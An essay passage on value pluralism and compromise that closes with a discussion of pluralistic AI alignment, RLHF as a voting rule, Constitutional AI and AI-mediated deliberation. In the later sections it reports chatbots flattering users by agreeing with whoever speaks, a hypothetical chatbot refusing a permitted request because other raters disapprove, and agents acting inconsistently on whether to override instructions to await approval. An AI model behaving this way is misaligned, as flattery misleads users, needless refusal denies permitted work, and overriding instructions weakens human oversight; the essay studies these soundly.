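Each member is consistent, but the panel accepts both reasons for funding prevention and then refuses to fund it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit generalized it in 2002, and it is now known as the discursive dilemma.

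If the panel votes only on the reasons and accepts the conclusion that follows, it will fund prevention even though two of its three members oppose doing so. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will reject prevention but be unable to give the public a reason that most of its members share. Pettit thinks that voting on the reasons fits deliberative democracy better, because the group can then explain its decision. But this gives power to whoever decides which statements count as the reasons, much as setting the order of votes gives power to the chair when majority preferences form a cycle.

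Discussion can make the panel's majority judgments consistent without making its members agree about values. If evidence convinces Member 3 that prevention would save more lives, all three members will accept that claim. Their opinions about funding will then depend only on whether they think lives saved should settle the budget, so the majority view on funding must match the majority views on the reasons for it. Member 2 will still think that the others care too much about the number of lives saved.

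### Better facts and missing options

Some apparent conflicts of value disappear when people learn more. Suppose a nurse tells the health board that most of the screening would take place in its poorest districts, and the board raises prevention's score on help for the worst off from 3 to 5. Prevention now wins at any weight above 0.2. Since the board could not defend a weight below 0.3, it can choose prevention without deciding exactly how much each value counts.

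Someone may also suggest a new option. Suppose mobile teams could treat urgent cases and offer vaccinations on the same visit, and this plan scores 7 on total health and 6 on help for the worst off. It is at least as good as urgent care on both values. With prevention's original scores, it also beats prevention at any weight below 0.75. The board can adopt it even if its members never agree on a weight. Finding a good option that is missing from the agenda may do more good than any improvement in the voting rule.

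But discussion reveals such things only if people say what they know, and they may not want to when their values differ. Suppose one board member puts a weight of 0.3 on total health and another 0.4. With the original scores, both favour urgent care. The first member then learns that prevention deserves a 4 rather than a 3 on help for the worst off. She would still prefer urgent care, but her colleague would switch to prevention, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

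List reviews game theory research that generalizes this problem. People do best by sharing information honestly if they would all agree on the right decision once they had all the facts, but some may do better by misleading the others if they would still disagree. Requiring unanimity seems to make this more likely, while majority rule can sometimes make honesty the better policy. Deliberation may therefore work less well in conflicts of value than in disputes about facts, which would weaken the case for recommending it mainly for conflicts of value.

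Suppose the three members of a committee have been honest, have found no better option and accept the original scores. Their weights on total health are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, all defensible. If they vote on the programmes, urgent care wins by two to one. If they average their weights instead, they get 0.45, and prevention wins by 5.25 to 5.1. The result depends on whether they combine their opinions about the programmes or their opinions about the values.

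Averaging reflects how far apart the members are, but it encourages them to exaggerate. The member at 0.35 could bring urgent care back by claiming a weight of 0.1. An average also makes most sense if each weight is an estimate of a correct answer, and pluralists doubt that there is one. Voting avoids these problems, but it ignores how much more the member at 0.60 cares about total health than the others do. More discussion might persuade a member to change her weight, but neither the facts nor the voting rules require her to. The committee can still vote or bargain over the remaining disagreement, although neither will show that the losing member weighed the values wrongly.

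## Compromise and its limits

The two committee members who favour urgent care could outvote the third, but they might instead agree to open fewer emergency beds and spend the rest of the money on vaccination. All three would sign this plan, although two would still prefer more beds and the third a full prevention programme.

A compromise is an agreement in which each side gives up part of what it wants and accepts terms it thinks worse than its own. If the three members had reached a consensus, they would all have come to think the plan was best. A vote would have defeated the third member without requiring the other two to give up anything. The philosopher Peter Singer nevertheless calls majority rule "a paradigm of a fair compromise", because people can accept it as a way of taking turns. Bellamy (1999), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, replies that this assumes nobody is always on the losing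 side. That assumption fails for the two councillors who lost ten votes over the sacred hills.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006) that the clearest compromises also break a deadlock, are reached without either side coercing the other, and show some recognition of the other side's point of view. If the quarry company fences off the summit only to stop the worshippers complaining, it has made a concession without recognising their point of view.

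Crowder thinks pluralists have a reason to look for compromises. Clemens explains in *Wertepluralismus ohne Relativismus* that people who have no general reason to rank one basic value above another will hesitate to let one win completely. They will prefer a decision that gives some weight to each, though they still have to work out how much. This is a reasonable starting point, but some compromises serve neither value. A quarry on half the hill might desecrate all of it and still be too small to make money. A compromise between people also may not be a compromise between the values at stake. If the company and its workers split the difference over wages, both have compromised, but neither was defending the hill's sacredness.

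### One school dispute, four settlements

Bellamy distinguishes four ways of handling value conflicts and names them after the people who use them: traders, trimmers, segregators and negotiators. One of his examples is religious schooling in a society with several faiths. Suppose a town funds church schools. Muslim parents want the same support for a school of their own, and secular parents want the town to stop funding religious schools.

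*Traders* exchange concessions. The secular councillors might vote for the Muslim school if the Muslim councillors vote for a swimming pool. Both groups can gain if they care about the two issues to different degrees. But a group's gains depend on what it can offer, and a faith with no council seats has no votes to exchange. Bellamy also doubts that people can assign an exchange value to commitments that are part of who they are.

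*Trimmers* keep the divisive question off the agenda. The name comes from Lord Halifax, a seventeenth-century English politician, who compared trimming to keeping a boat level. The councillors might agree never to discuss the worth of any religion, and to fund only schools that teach uncontroversial subjects. This apparently neutral policy gives the secular parents what they asked for and leaves out what devout parents think matters most. Bellamy makes a similar complaint about treating abortion as a matter of private choice. He says that only people who already see a moral difference between a foetus and a baby will be happy to set the question aside.

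*Segregators* keep the groups apart. Each faith could take a share of the budget and run its own schools, much as the Netherlands agreed in 1917 to fund religious schools on the same terms as public ones. Bellamy objects that the groups are divided internally and that people disagree about where one group ends and another begins. Muslim parents who wanted music lessons for their daughters, for example, might have to accept whatever the school's leaders decided.

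*Negotiators* explain their claims in terms the others can recognise, and look for a solution everyone can accept. The Muslim parents could point out that the town already funds church schools and ask for equal treatment. The secular parents could reply that children of different faiths should get to know one another. The town might then fund the new school but require every religious school to reserve some places for other children. If that failed, the groups might find they shared a second choice, a possibility Bellamy takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Parents who want public money only for their own faith might still choose secular schools for everyone over paying for other people's religions.

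Sometimes it helps to describe the dispute differently. Margalit suggests that if Jews and Muslims could treat their conflict over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as one about who uses the site rather than who is sovereign there, they would have taken the main step towards a compromise.

Bellamy thinks pluralists should prefer negotiation, because negotiators have to find out what each value requires in the particular case, while the other methods avoid the conflict of values. This fits the pluralist view that good reasons for a choice often come from its circumstances. He accepts that the other methods can help get hostile parties talking. *The Normality of Constitutional Politics*, a later paper by Bellamy and Schönlau (2003), is more accepting of them and treats bargaining, avoiding the issue and procedures such as voting as ordinary political techniques, each with merits that depend on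 the dispute. The later view seems wiser. If people in the town have recently been burning one another's shops, separate schools may do more good for a few years than a searching discussion of religion.

Negotiation also has no place for people who refuse to justify themselves to outsiders, such as believers who say that nobody can see the truth without first accepting their creed. Bellamy reasonably sees no point in negotiating with them, but their children still need schools, so the council will have to overrule them or use one of the other methods.

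### Gray's modus vivendi

Gray asks less of the parties than Bellamy does. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues for a modus vivendi, meaning terms of peaceful coexistence that people can accept without sharing values. According to a review published by the Hoover Institution, he bases this on value pluralism and contrasts it with the search for a single ideal regime.

Under a modus vivendi, the Muslims might accept separate schools because they will never control the council, and the Christians might accept them because riots are ruining their shops. Each group need only find that peace serves its own purposes better than conflict. It does not have to think that the other lives well, or even understand the other's reasons. Another town could reach quite different terms, liberal or illiberal, and Gray would not think that one of the towns must have made a mistake.

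Rawls worried that such an agreement lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. If the Christians became a large majority, they might see no reason to keep paying for the Muslim school. Gray could answer that agreement on principles doesn't last for ever either.

A peaceful settlement can also be terrible. Suppose the elders of both faiths agree that each community may beat anyone who tries to leave it. This might end the riots for decades. Gray would reject it, because he thinks that any legitimate settlement must respect a "universal minimum content of morality" (quoted in Bacon 2010). This minimum excludes evils such as torture and persecution, which stand in the way of almost any kind of good life.

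This minimum rules out the beatings but does not help the town decide which schools to fund. It also gives little guidance when preventing one evil risks another, for example if arresting the elders would restart the riots. Crowder has a similar reservation about lists of the goods that matter most to human beings. Such a list reduces the problem of conflicting values, but the goods on it can still conflict. Clemens gives the example of compulsory vaccination, which sets bodily health against bodily integrity.

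Gray could add requirements to the minimum, such as a set of human rights, but then the elders could complain that he had ranked safety above piety for everyone, much as he accuses liberals of ranking liberty above other values. Bacon argues that Gray's position reintroduces parts of the Enlightenment liberalism that Gray claims to reject. In *Pluralism After Liberalism*, Mehta (1997) had already said of Gray's earlier work that any half-decent modus vivendi in modern conditions would look more like liberalism than Gray supposed.

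Gray's best reply is that the minimum protects the conditions for pursuing any good, so it does not rank one good above another. Someone who lives in fear of a beating will find it hard to pursue either piety or art. This explains what is wrong from the victim's point of view, but the elder who orders the beatings can still live his own life undisturbed. To condemn the elder, Gray, like Crowder, needs the extra premise that other people's lives matter. Once Gray relies on that premise, he can't object to liberals merely because they put some things first.

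### Rotten compromises

Margalit also thinks peace can justify an agreement that is not just. The New York Review of Books connects this with his earlier view that political thought should focus on avoiding evils instead of achieving ideal justice. But he thinks people should refuse some agreements no matter what they would gain.

Margalit calls an agreement a *rotten compromise* if it establishes or maintains a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims are usually not party to the agreement. He singles out these wrongs because he thinks morality depends on recognising our shared humanity, which such an order denies. He would allow a rotten compromise only to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

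Margalit's main test case is the United States Constitution. To form a union, its framers accepted slavery, allowed the import of slaves until 1808, and required states to hand over slaves who had escaped from other states. He asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that the union would help to end slavery. Even if they could, he thinks the end of slavery had to be in sight within about a generation, because it is wrong to sacrifice people alive now to give later generations a better life. He concludes that the 1808 clause was at the limit of what this test allows. This conclusion is generous to the framers, since the clause concerned only imports, and slavery lasted until 1865.

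Bellamy rejects the later deals that kept the slave and free states equal in voting power. He argues that the supporters of slavery could not defend it in terms that everybody could accept. This test rules out more agreements than Margalit's, because an agreement that is unfair but not cruel can also fail it.

The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, fits Margalit's definition less well. He thinks a decent German government could have made a moral argument for the same terms, so the agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it. Margalit therefore has one test for the terms of an agreement and another, harder to apply, for the people who make it. Commonweal's review of his later book on the subject notes that he finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler because Stalin's regime, though cruel, did not reject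 shared humanity in the same way. Many of the regime's prisoners would have found that distinction hard to see. The National's *Let's not make a deal* adds that such decisions depend on judging who is really compromising and who is deceiving themselves.

Crowder complains that it is unclear which compromises belong in this class. According to Clemens, Crowder also finds the class too narrow, because a compromise can be bad without involving inhuman treatment or an inhuman regime. This second complaint is a little unfair, since Margalit never suggests that all other compromises are good. But most councils will never have to decide whether to make a deal with someone like Hitler, and they still need a way to recognise ordinary bad compromises.

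Crowder suggests judging compromises by the norms he derives from pluralism: "value diversity, personal autonomy, and inclusive democracy". Suppose the town lets the leaders of each faith decide whether a pupil may move to another school. This compromise is not cruel enough to be rotten, but Crowder can still object that it sacrifices autonomy, because a girl who wants to study physics may be unable to leave a school that doesn't teach it. He can also object that the process was not very inclusive if the leaders agreed to the compromise without consulting pupils or dissenting parents.

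The leaders could reply that their control over transfers preserves distinctive schools, which protects a wider range of values. When autonomy conflicts with toleration of cultural minorities, Crowder gives more weight to autonomy, partly because people need to think for themselves when no ranking of values settles what they should do. Someone who values piety more than autonomy can dispute this, and the priority problem makes it hard to prove them wrong. The norms are still useful for identifying losses that defenders of a compromise should have to justify.

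### What the weaker side gets

In the Book of Genesis, Abraham buys a burial place for his wife Sarah from Ephron for 400 silver shekels. Margalit supposes that the land was worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between would have left both better off, and the halfway point was 325. But Abraham had to bury his wife quickly, while Ephron could wait. The price may therefore reflect Abraham's hurry more than a fair balance between the two men.

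The same thing can happen when people compromise over values. If talks about the quarry fail, the council will vote seven to two to let the company have the whole hill, so the worshippers may accept a fence around the summit. Their acceptance would reflect their weak bargaining position rather than the hill's worth. Requiring both sides to meet halfway would not solve the problem, because the company could ask for two hills to get one.

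In *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate!*, Spang argues that a fair compromise consists of fair concessions, and that people should reach it by discussing their reasons instead of bargaining. When Bellamy recommends negotiation, he means something similar. Discussion might persuade some of the seven councillors to offer more than they have to, and Margalit thinks a strong party may do this to show that it recognises the other side. But if discussion fails, the worshippers still lose the hill, so they depend on their opponents' goodwill. Bellamy accepts that compromise requires at least a rough equality of power between groups with "a real power to be awkward".

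A legal right can provide some of that power. If a court would stop any quarry that destroyed a place of worship, the hill would stay as it was unless the two sides agreed, so the company would have to offer the worshippers something they wanted. To keep the right from giving the worshippers a veto, the law might require only that the company prove it had no other workable site.

People also have to compromise over what rights there should be. Bellamy and Schönlau studied the convention that finished drafting the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights in October 2000. They thought its conditions were about as good for deliberation as one could realistically expect. It had 62 members, few enough for all to take part, and it held most of its debates in public. The members still disagreed about whether to include social rights and whether the Charter should be legally binding. The chairman,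 Roman Herzog, had them draft it as if it would be binding, which let them work together without settling whether it should be. All but two eventually accepted the text.

Bellamy and Schönlau think compromise was easier because members who disagreed on one question often agreed on another. An insular minority has no such shifting allies, so it would have little chance of bargaining for the rights it needs. This is a good argument for Crowder's view that compromise needs a framework of norms, because without one a weak group's protection depends on the same bargaining that threatens it. Bellamy would rather spread political power more widely than rely on a bill of rights. He allows that some minorities may need reserved seats, but the majority would have to agree to provide them.

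## Whose values an AI system should serve

A resident who cannot decide what she thinks about the quarry may ask an AI chatbot. Its answer will depend partly on how a company trained it, and it answers similar questions for people all over the world who disagree about what matters. Researchers on *pluralistic alignment* study how to make AI systems represent or serve people whose values differ. Like the health board, they have to weigh values against one another and combine the opinions of many people.

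### How comparisons become a score

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers also train it on people's judgments of its answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. Raters read a question with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
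2. Developers use these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that can give any answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

In the reward model, the gap between two answers' scores usually determines the predicted share of raters who prefer one to the other. If answer P scores higher than answer Q by *d*, the predicted share who prefer P is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Suppose P favours the quarry, Q opposes it, and 60 per cent of raters prefer P. The prediction matches this result when P's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that only maximises reward will then always give P, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred Q.

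Developers usually also limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour, which softens this result. If the model was equally likely to give P or Q before training, then in the ideal case training makes the odds of P against Q equal to 1.5 to the power β, where developers set β to control how strongly the scores change the model. P appears 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, 88 per cent if β is 5 and 98 per cent if β is 10. How often the model gives Q therefore depends on this setting as well as on the raters. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent developers replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before they build the reward model, so a 60–40 split is treated the same as a unanimous one.

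Treating disagreement as noise makes sense for some questions. If 40 per cent of raters prefer a summary that contains a factual error, they probably missed the error. But the raters who prefer Q may have read both answers carefully and care more about the hill. The reward model gives P the same lead of 0.41 whether those raters made a mistake or care more about the hill. Like the council's 7–2 vote, that lead reflects how many people preferred an answer and doesn't measure how much jobs or sacred places are worth.

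### The voting rule inside the training

When there are more than two answers, pooling the comparisons works much like the Borda rule, the points system that the health board could have used to avoid cycles. Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case, in which developers know how raters would judge every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score. In that case, the model ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, which gives the same ranking as the Borda rule.

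In the health example, this rule chose programme B although three of the five committee members ranked A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of rankings, with colours instead of programmes, to show how AI training can pass over a majority's favourite.

*Jackpot!* treats this result as counterintuitive, but a pluralist might defend it, because nobody ranked B last and two members ranked A last. The Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves. The usual complaint is that it also favours bland answers, which on the quarry might mean a paragraph about the importance of listening to everyone.

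This rule lets a third option affect the ranking of two others, which is harder to defend. In AI training, a language model usually writes the candidate answers, so the ranking of two answers can depend on what else the model wrote. For example, adding ten rewordings of one answer can change the scores of all the others.

Arrow's theorem implies that no voting rule avoids every difficulty of this kind, but AI training adds others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by adding up its features, such as length or politeness, with one weight for each feature. The standard way of fitting those weights can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses two almost identical answers. The weights that best fit the rest of the data can put this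 pair in the wrong order, and correcting the mistake would barely improve the overall fit. The method can also contradict the majority on pairs of answers where a different set of weights would have agreed with the majority.

This result applies to a particular kind of reward model, and researchers have found ways around it. If the reward model can give each answer any score, unanimous preferences prevail again. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the 2024 paper restores the missing guarantees with a different voting rule, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy do so by giving some comparisons more weight. But following the majority more reliably does not help the minority. Halpern and colleagues describe another method, which trains directly on head-to-head comparisons instead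 of reducing them to scores. Yet if there are only two answers and raters split 60–40, maximising wins against the alternatives still means always giving P, the majority's answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that a system's answers should reflect the size of the groups that prefer them.

Pooling also applies other people's preferences to matters that may be none of their business. Suppose Lewd, from Sen's example, asks a chatbot for a sexual story, and most raters disapprove of such stories. The pooled reward would lead the chatbot to refuse because of what other people want Lewd to read. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites an argument that training of this kind must override some personal preferences. A town can have only one law on Sunday closing, but a chatbot can write a different story for each person who asks, so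 it often doesn't need a common answer.

### Showing, adapting and matching

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that a system could do when people disagree.

- *Overton pluralism*: it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Asked about the quarry, it would explain the case for jobs, the case for the hill and perhaps the case for quarrying somewhere else. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
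- *Steerable pluralism*: it faithfully adopts a perspective that somebody specifies. It could help a worshipper write a speech against the quarry and a labourer write one in favour.
- *Distributional pluralism*: it gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70 per cent of the district supported the quarry, so would 70 per cent of its answers.

These suit different purposes. A system that matches the population is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it. It would serve a resident seeking advice poorly, because she would get one answer, in effect chosen at random, without learning that there was another. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard training makes models worse at matching populations, which is to be expected if training turns a 60–40 split into something closer to 98–2.

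Each form requires somebody to make a contested judgment. If a chatbot presents every reasonable view, somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and a generous list may give a baseless claim the same space as a well-supported one. If it adapts to any perspective, somebody must decide whether that includes racist ones, and a prompt to answer "as a Muslim" may produce a stereotype. If it matches a population, somebody must choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing patterns of opinion partly reflect inequality. For example, if few worshippers answer surveys, a system that matches the survey results will underrepresent their views.

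Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a model can match a population's opinions on average and still be seriously wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other support a policy. A model that reversed the two figures would be wrong about both groups but exactly right about the average, 50 per cent. Of the 70 works they survey, 29 state both what a system should do with disagreement and whose real opinions define success. These works yield 38 combinations of aim and population, of which 18 concern matching, 16 adapting, and only four presenting a range of views.

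That is a pity, because presenting a range of views is the form that value pluralists have most reason to want. All three definitions start from differences between people, so they are closer to Rawls's reasonable pluralism than to Berlin's view of values. The councillor who was torn over Sunday closing sees the point of several perspectives, so a chatbot cannot help her by adopting hers. It could help her by explaining what would be lost under each option, which takes more than listing other people's positions.

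A system that presents many views overall may still show each user only her own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, attribute this to trained chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to. If a worshipper says the quarry is an outrage and a labourer says it is a lifeline, the chatbot may tell each of them that they are right. Its answers would then vary as much as the users' opinions do, but neither user would learn anything about the conflict. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a chatbot to change its position when given a good argument, not just because a user insists. In a small test, with 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and did poorly by this standard. Newer models have since replaced both, so the test is more useful as a guide to what to measure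 than as evidence about current systems.

### Principles that the public helps to write

Developers can also train a model to follow written principles. In Anthropic's version, called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the results. Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is much harder to do with a reward model's scores.

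Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that are fair to people with different beliefs and that those people could endorse on reflection. Developers do not have to discover the true morality first. They might start from what different moral traditions already agree on, such as basic human rights. They might ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they might combine people's actual views through voting or discussion. In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel describes alignment as treating people's competing claims on an AI system fairly.

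None of these routes avoids hard choices. Agreement on human rights rules out helping a torturer, but it gives little guidance on how frankly a chatbot should talk to a dying patient. The veil of ignorance has no single obvious result either. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) points out that Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi showed that they would maximise average welfare if they thought themselves equally likely to be anyone and maximised their own expected welfare. Combining people's actual views requires choosing a voting rule.

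A pluralist may also ask why fairness should come before other values. Gabriel can reply that he is choosing principles for systems that people with very different beliefs have to live with, and that fairness matters especially there. Pluralists accept this kind of reason because it does not depend on a general ranking of values.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues describe turning widely supported proposals into a constitution, training a model on it, and comparing that model with one that followed a constitution written by Anthropic's staff. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness.

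This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public can settle conflicts of value this way, because the method favoured proposals that people on different sides of the vote could support, and so tended to leave out whatever divided them most. Even popular principles can conflict when a model applies them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) says that the instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. If a teenager asks how to fast for a week, the model has to decide how much each principle matters in her case, and the principles don't specify this. Spizzirri concludes from Berlin that there are no correct weights. But Berlin thought that people can reason well about particular cases without general weights, so Spizzirri's argument counts against a fixed formula more than against written principles,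 which leave room for judgment.

### Discussion with machines, and by machines

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", a system designed to help a group find common ground. Each member writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks one with a voting rule. Members then criticise the statement, and the model revises it. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time.

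A statement that everyone likes may leave out the disagreement that Bourke wants people to notice, but participants can at least object to the draft if they are present. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part in a discussion on people's behalf. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 746 participants. Each participant helped divide an imaginary budget between four priorities in AI policy. If the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Every participant tried three processes in random order.

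| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, which participants gave at the end when comparing all three processes, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

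The participant was the only human in the study's "direct discussion". When the researchers asked people to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split. The study therefore does not show that agents are nearly as good as a citizens' assembly.

People who took part themselves changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for people who sent an agent. The gap is small, and nobody knows whether the changes were improvements. But it suggests a drawback of sending an agent that matters for Bourke's argument. If an agent hears why a widow needs her bus, the person it represents doesn't hear it, and so has no occasion to change their mind.

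The agents also had trouble representing disagreement. Real worshippers would probably not have given up the hill so quickly. In an earlier part of the project, agents for simulated people held 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had the agents discuss budgets instead, so that more for one priority would mean less for another.

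Anthis and colleagues then ran 5,947 simulated budget discussions to see what gave an agent influence. Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and if they spoke later in each round. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 produced the most influential agents and Mistral Large the least influential. Young and Sanders worried that articulate people dominate discussion. With agents, the advantage may go to people who write pushier instructions or can afford a better model. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about that kind of manipulation. Designers can equalise message length and rotate the speaking order, but they have to know about an advantage before they can remove it.

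### Rights that raters and users cannot remove

More discussion does not protect people whom almost everyone is willing to harm. Neuman observes that a system trained to please a pool of raters is "aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice". If most raters approved of turning away tenants from an unpopular religion, the reward model would learn to give that practice a high score.

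Adding up scores creates a similar danger even when the raters mean well. Suppose a man asks an AI system to find his former wife's address. Giving the address might score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for her safety, while refusing might score 1 and 8. If both values count equally, giving the address wins with an average of 5 against 4.5. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a high score on one value can hide a severe violation of another, and recommend hard limits in such cases. A rule that first discarded every answer with a safety score below 5 would rule out giving the address, however high its helpfulness score.

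Such a rule works like a constitutional right. It can protect people from a user, as it does here. It can also protect a user from the majority, as a right to read what he likes would protect Lewd. As Berlin and Williams suggested for public policy, pluralists can defend a firm rule without believing that safety always outranks helpfulness.

Somebody still has to interpret the rule, and Waldron's question about judges applies even more strongly here. A court is at least separate from the government whose laws it reviews, but a company that writes the limits for its own product usually also decides what they mean and whether it has kept them.

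Fixed rights can also become outdated. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get consent before taking important actions. If users come to trust it as they would a friend, they may agree to almost anything, and the rule will no longer protect what it was meant to protect. He thinks the danger lies in closing principles to revision, not in having them. Constitutions deal with this by making rights hard but not impossible to change. Developers could likewise set some limits that raters and users cannot change, and allow a slower public procedure to revise them.

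A right also gives little protection if a system applies it erratically. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, an AI agent detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to act despite instructions to wait for legal approval. They accepted either decision and checked only for consistency. Rewording the situation without changing any relevant fact altered how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three jobs. Pluralists expect good decisions to vary with circumstances, but not with wording. Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from three deliberately difficult dilemmas, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a model will follow a principle just because its constitution contains it.

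### Who gets to choose

Bao and colleagues argue that averages conceal the cases where alignment is hardest. An answer can please most people and still fail the same minority every time, and developers who filter out examples on which raters disagree will miss this. To illustrate the problem, they wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 answers fully met their standard, which required a model to identify the difficulty and handle it suitably.

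Aggregation is sometimes unavoidable, however. A chatbot can explain both sides of a dispute about car-free streets, but a system that controls the traffic lights has to let the cars through or stop them. Wu and Bodhwani accept that pooling preferences is useful when a system must choose an action. Pooling also need not favour the majority. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how developers could build in aims other than maximising average welfare, and tests the method on data that includes kidney allocation and food charity. A developer could use such a method to give more weight to the people who would fare worst, and could publish how much the raters disagreed.

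But then somebody has to choose the aim. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without asking for whom, and what is sacrificed. His example is software that predicts crime from records of past arrests. It may serve the police who bought it while sending more patrols to districts where officers already made too many arrests. The people who live there are the most affected and have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem that better engineering alone will not solve.

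Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, makes the point with projects that did consult the public. In one, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to train a system that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. They then made 37,710 comparisons between images. People preferred the trained system's images to the original system's more often than the reverse. But *LIVS* (2025), which presents the data, reports that about half the comparisons were neutral. The training method needed a winner and a loser for each pair, so majority voting turned the participants' judgments into preferences for one image or the other. A neutral answer might have meant that the two designs were equally good, that they served different people, or that a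 picture could not settle the matter, and these call for different decisions.

In another project, 12 people rated 60 locations on 20 streets, and a model trained on their ratings then judged about 45,000 street images. Mushkani thinks that people affected by such systems should have a say in the categories, in how judgments are combined and in later revisions, and should have a way to appeal. He accepts that every system has to simplify, and he judges a system by whether its purpose is limited, whether it keeps a record of dissent and whether people can challenge the simplification.

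By that test, the largest developers share little authority. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, but their own staff write them and decide when to change them. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from different countries to judge answers to contested questions, compared the results with its document and made the changes it chose. After the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, Anthropic chose to add one principle from the public's version, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

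A company can reply that it is legally responsible for its product, that it knows more than the public about what training can achieve, and that a slow public process could leave a dangerous fault uncorrected for months. These are good reasons for it to keep control of technical details and emergencies, but they do not explain why it should make the final decision about how a chatbot discusses abortion, a subject on which engineers have no special expertise.

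### Users are not a citizenry

Developers who consult the public sometimes say this makes AI democratic. The comparison is useful insofar as it draws attention to people a company would otherwise ignore. But citizens have equal votes and can remove the people who govern them, whereas a company chooses and pays its raters. Among its users, a large business customer matters more to it than a pensioner with a free account. Many people the system affects are neither raters nor users. If the quarry company uses an AI system to write its application and answer objections, the worshippers have to live with the results even if they never use the system themselves.

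Customers can leave, a power that citizens mostly lack. A user who finds a chatbot preachy can try another, and competition may produce a greater variety of systems than any committee would. Pluralists should welcome this where the choice mainly affects the person who makes it. But the ability to leave does not help someone whose landlord, employer or local council has chosen the system. Competition may also reward the flattery that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, since many people like to hear that they are right.

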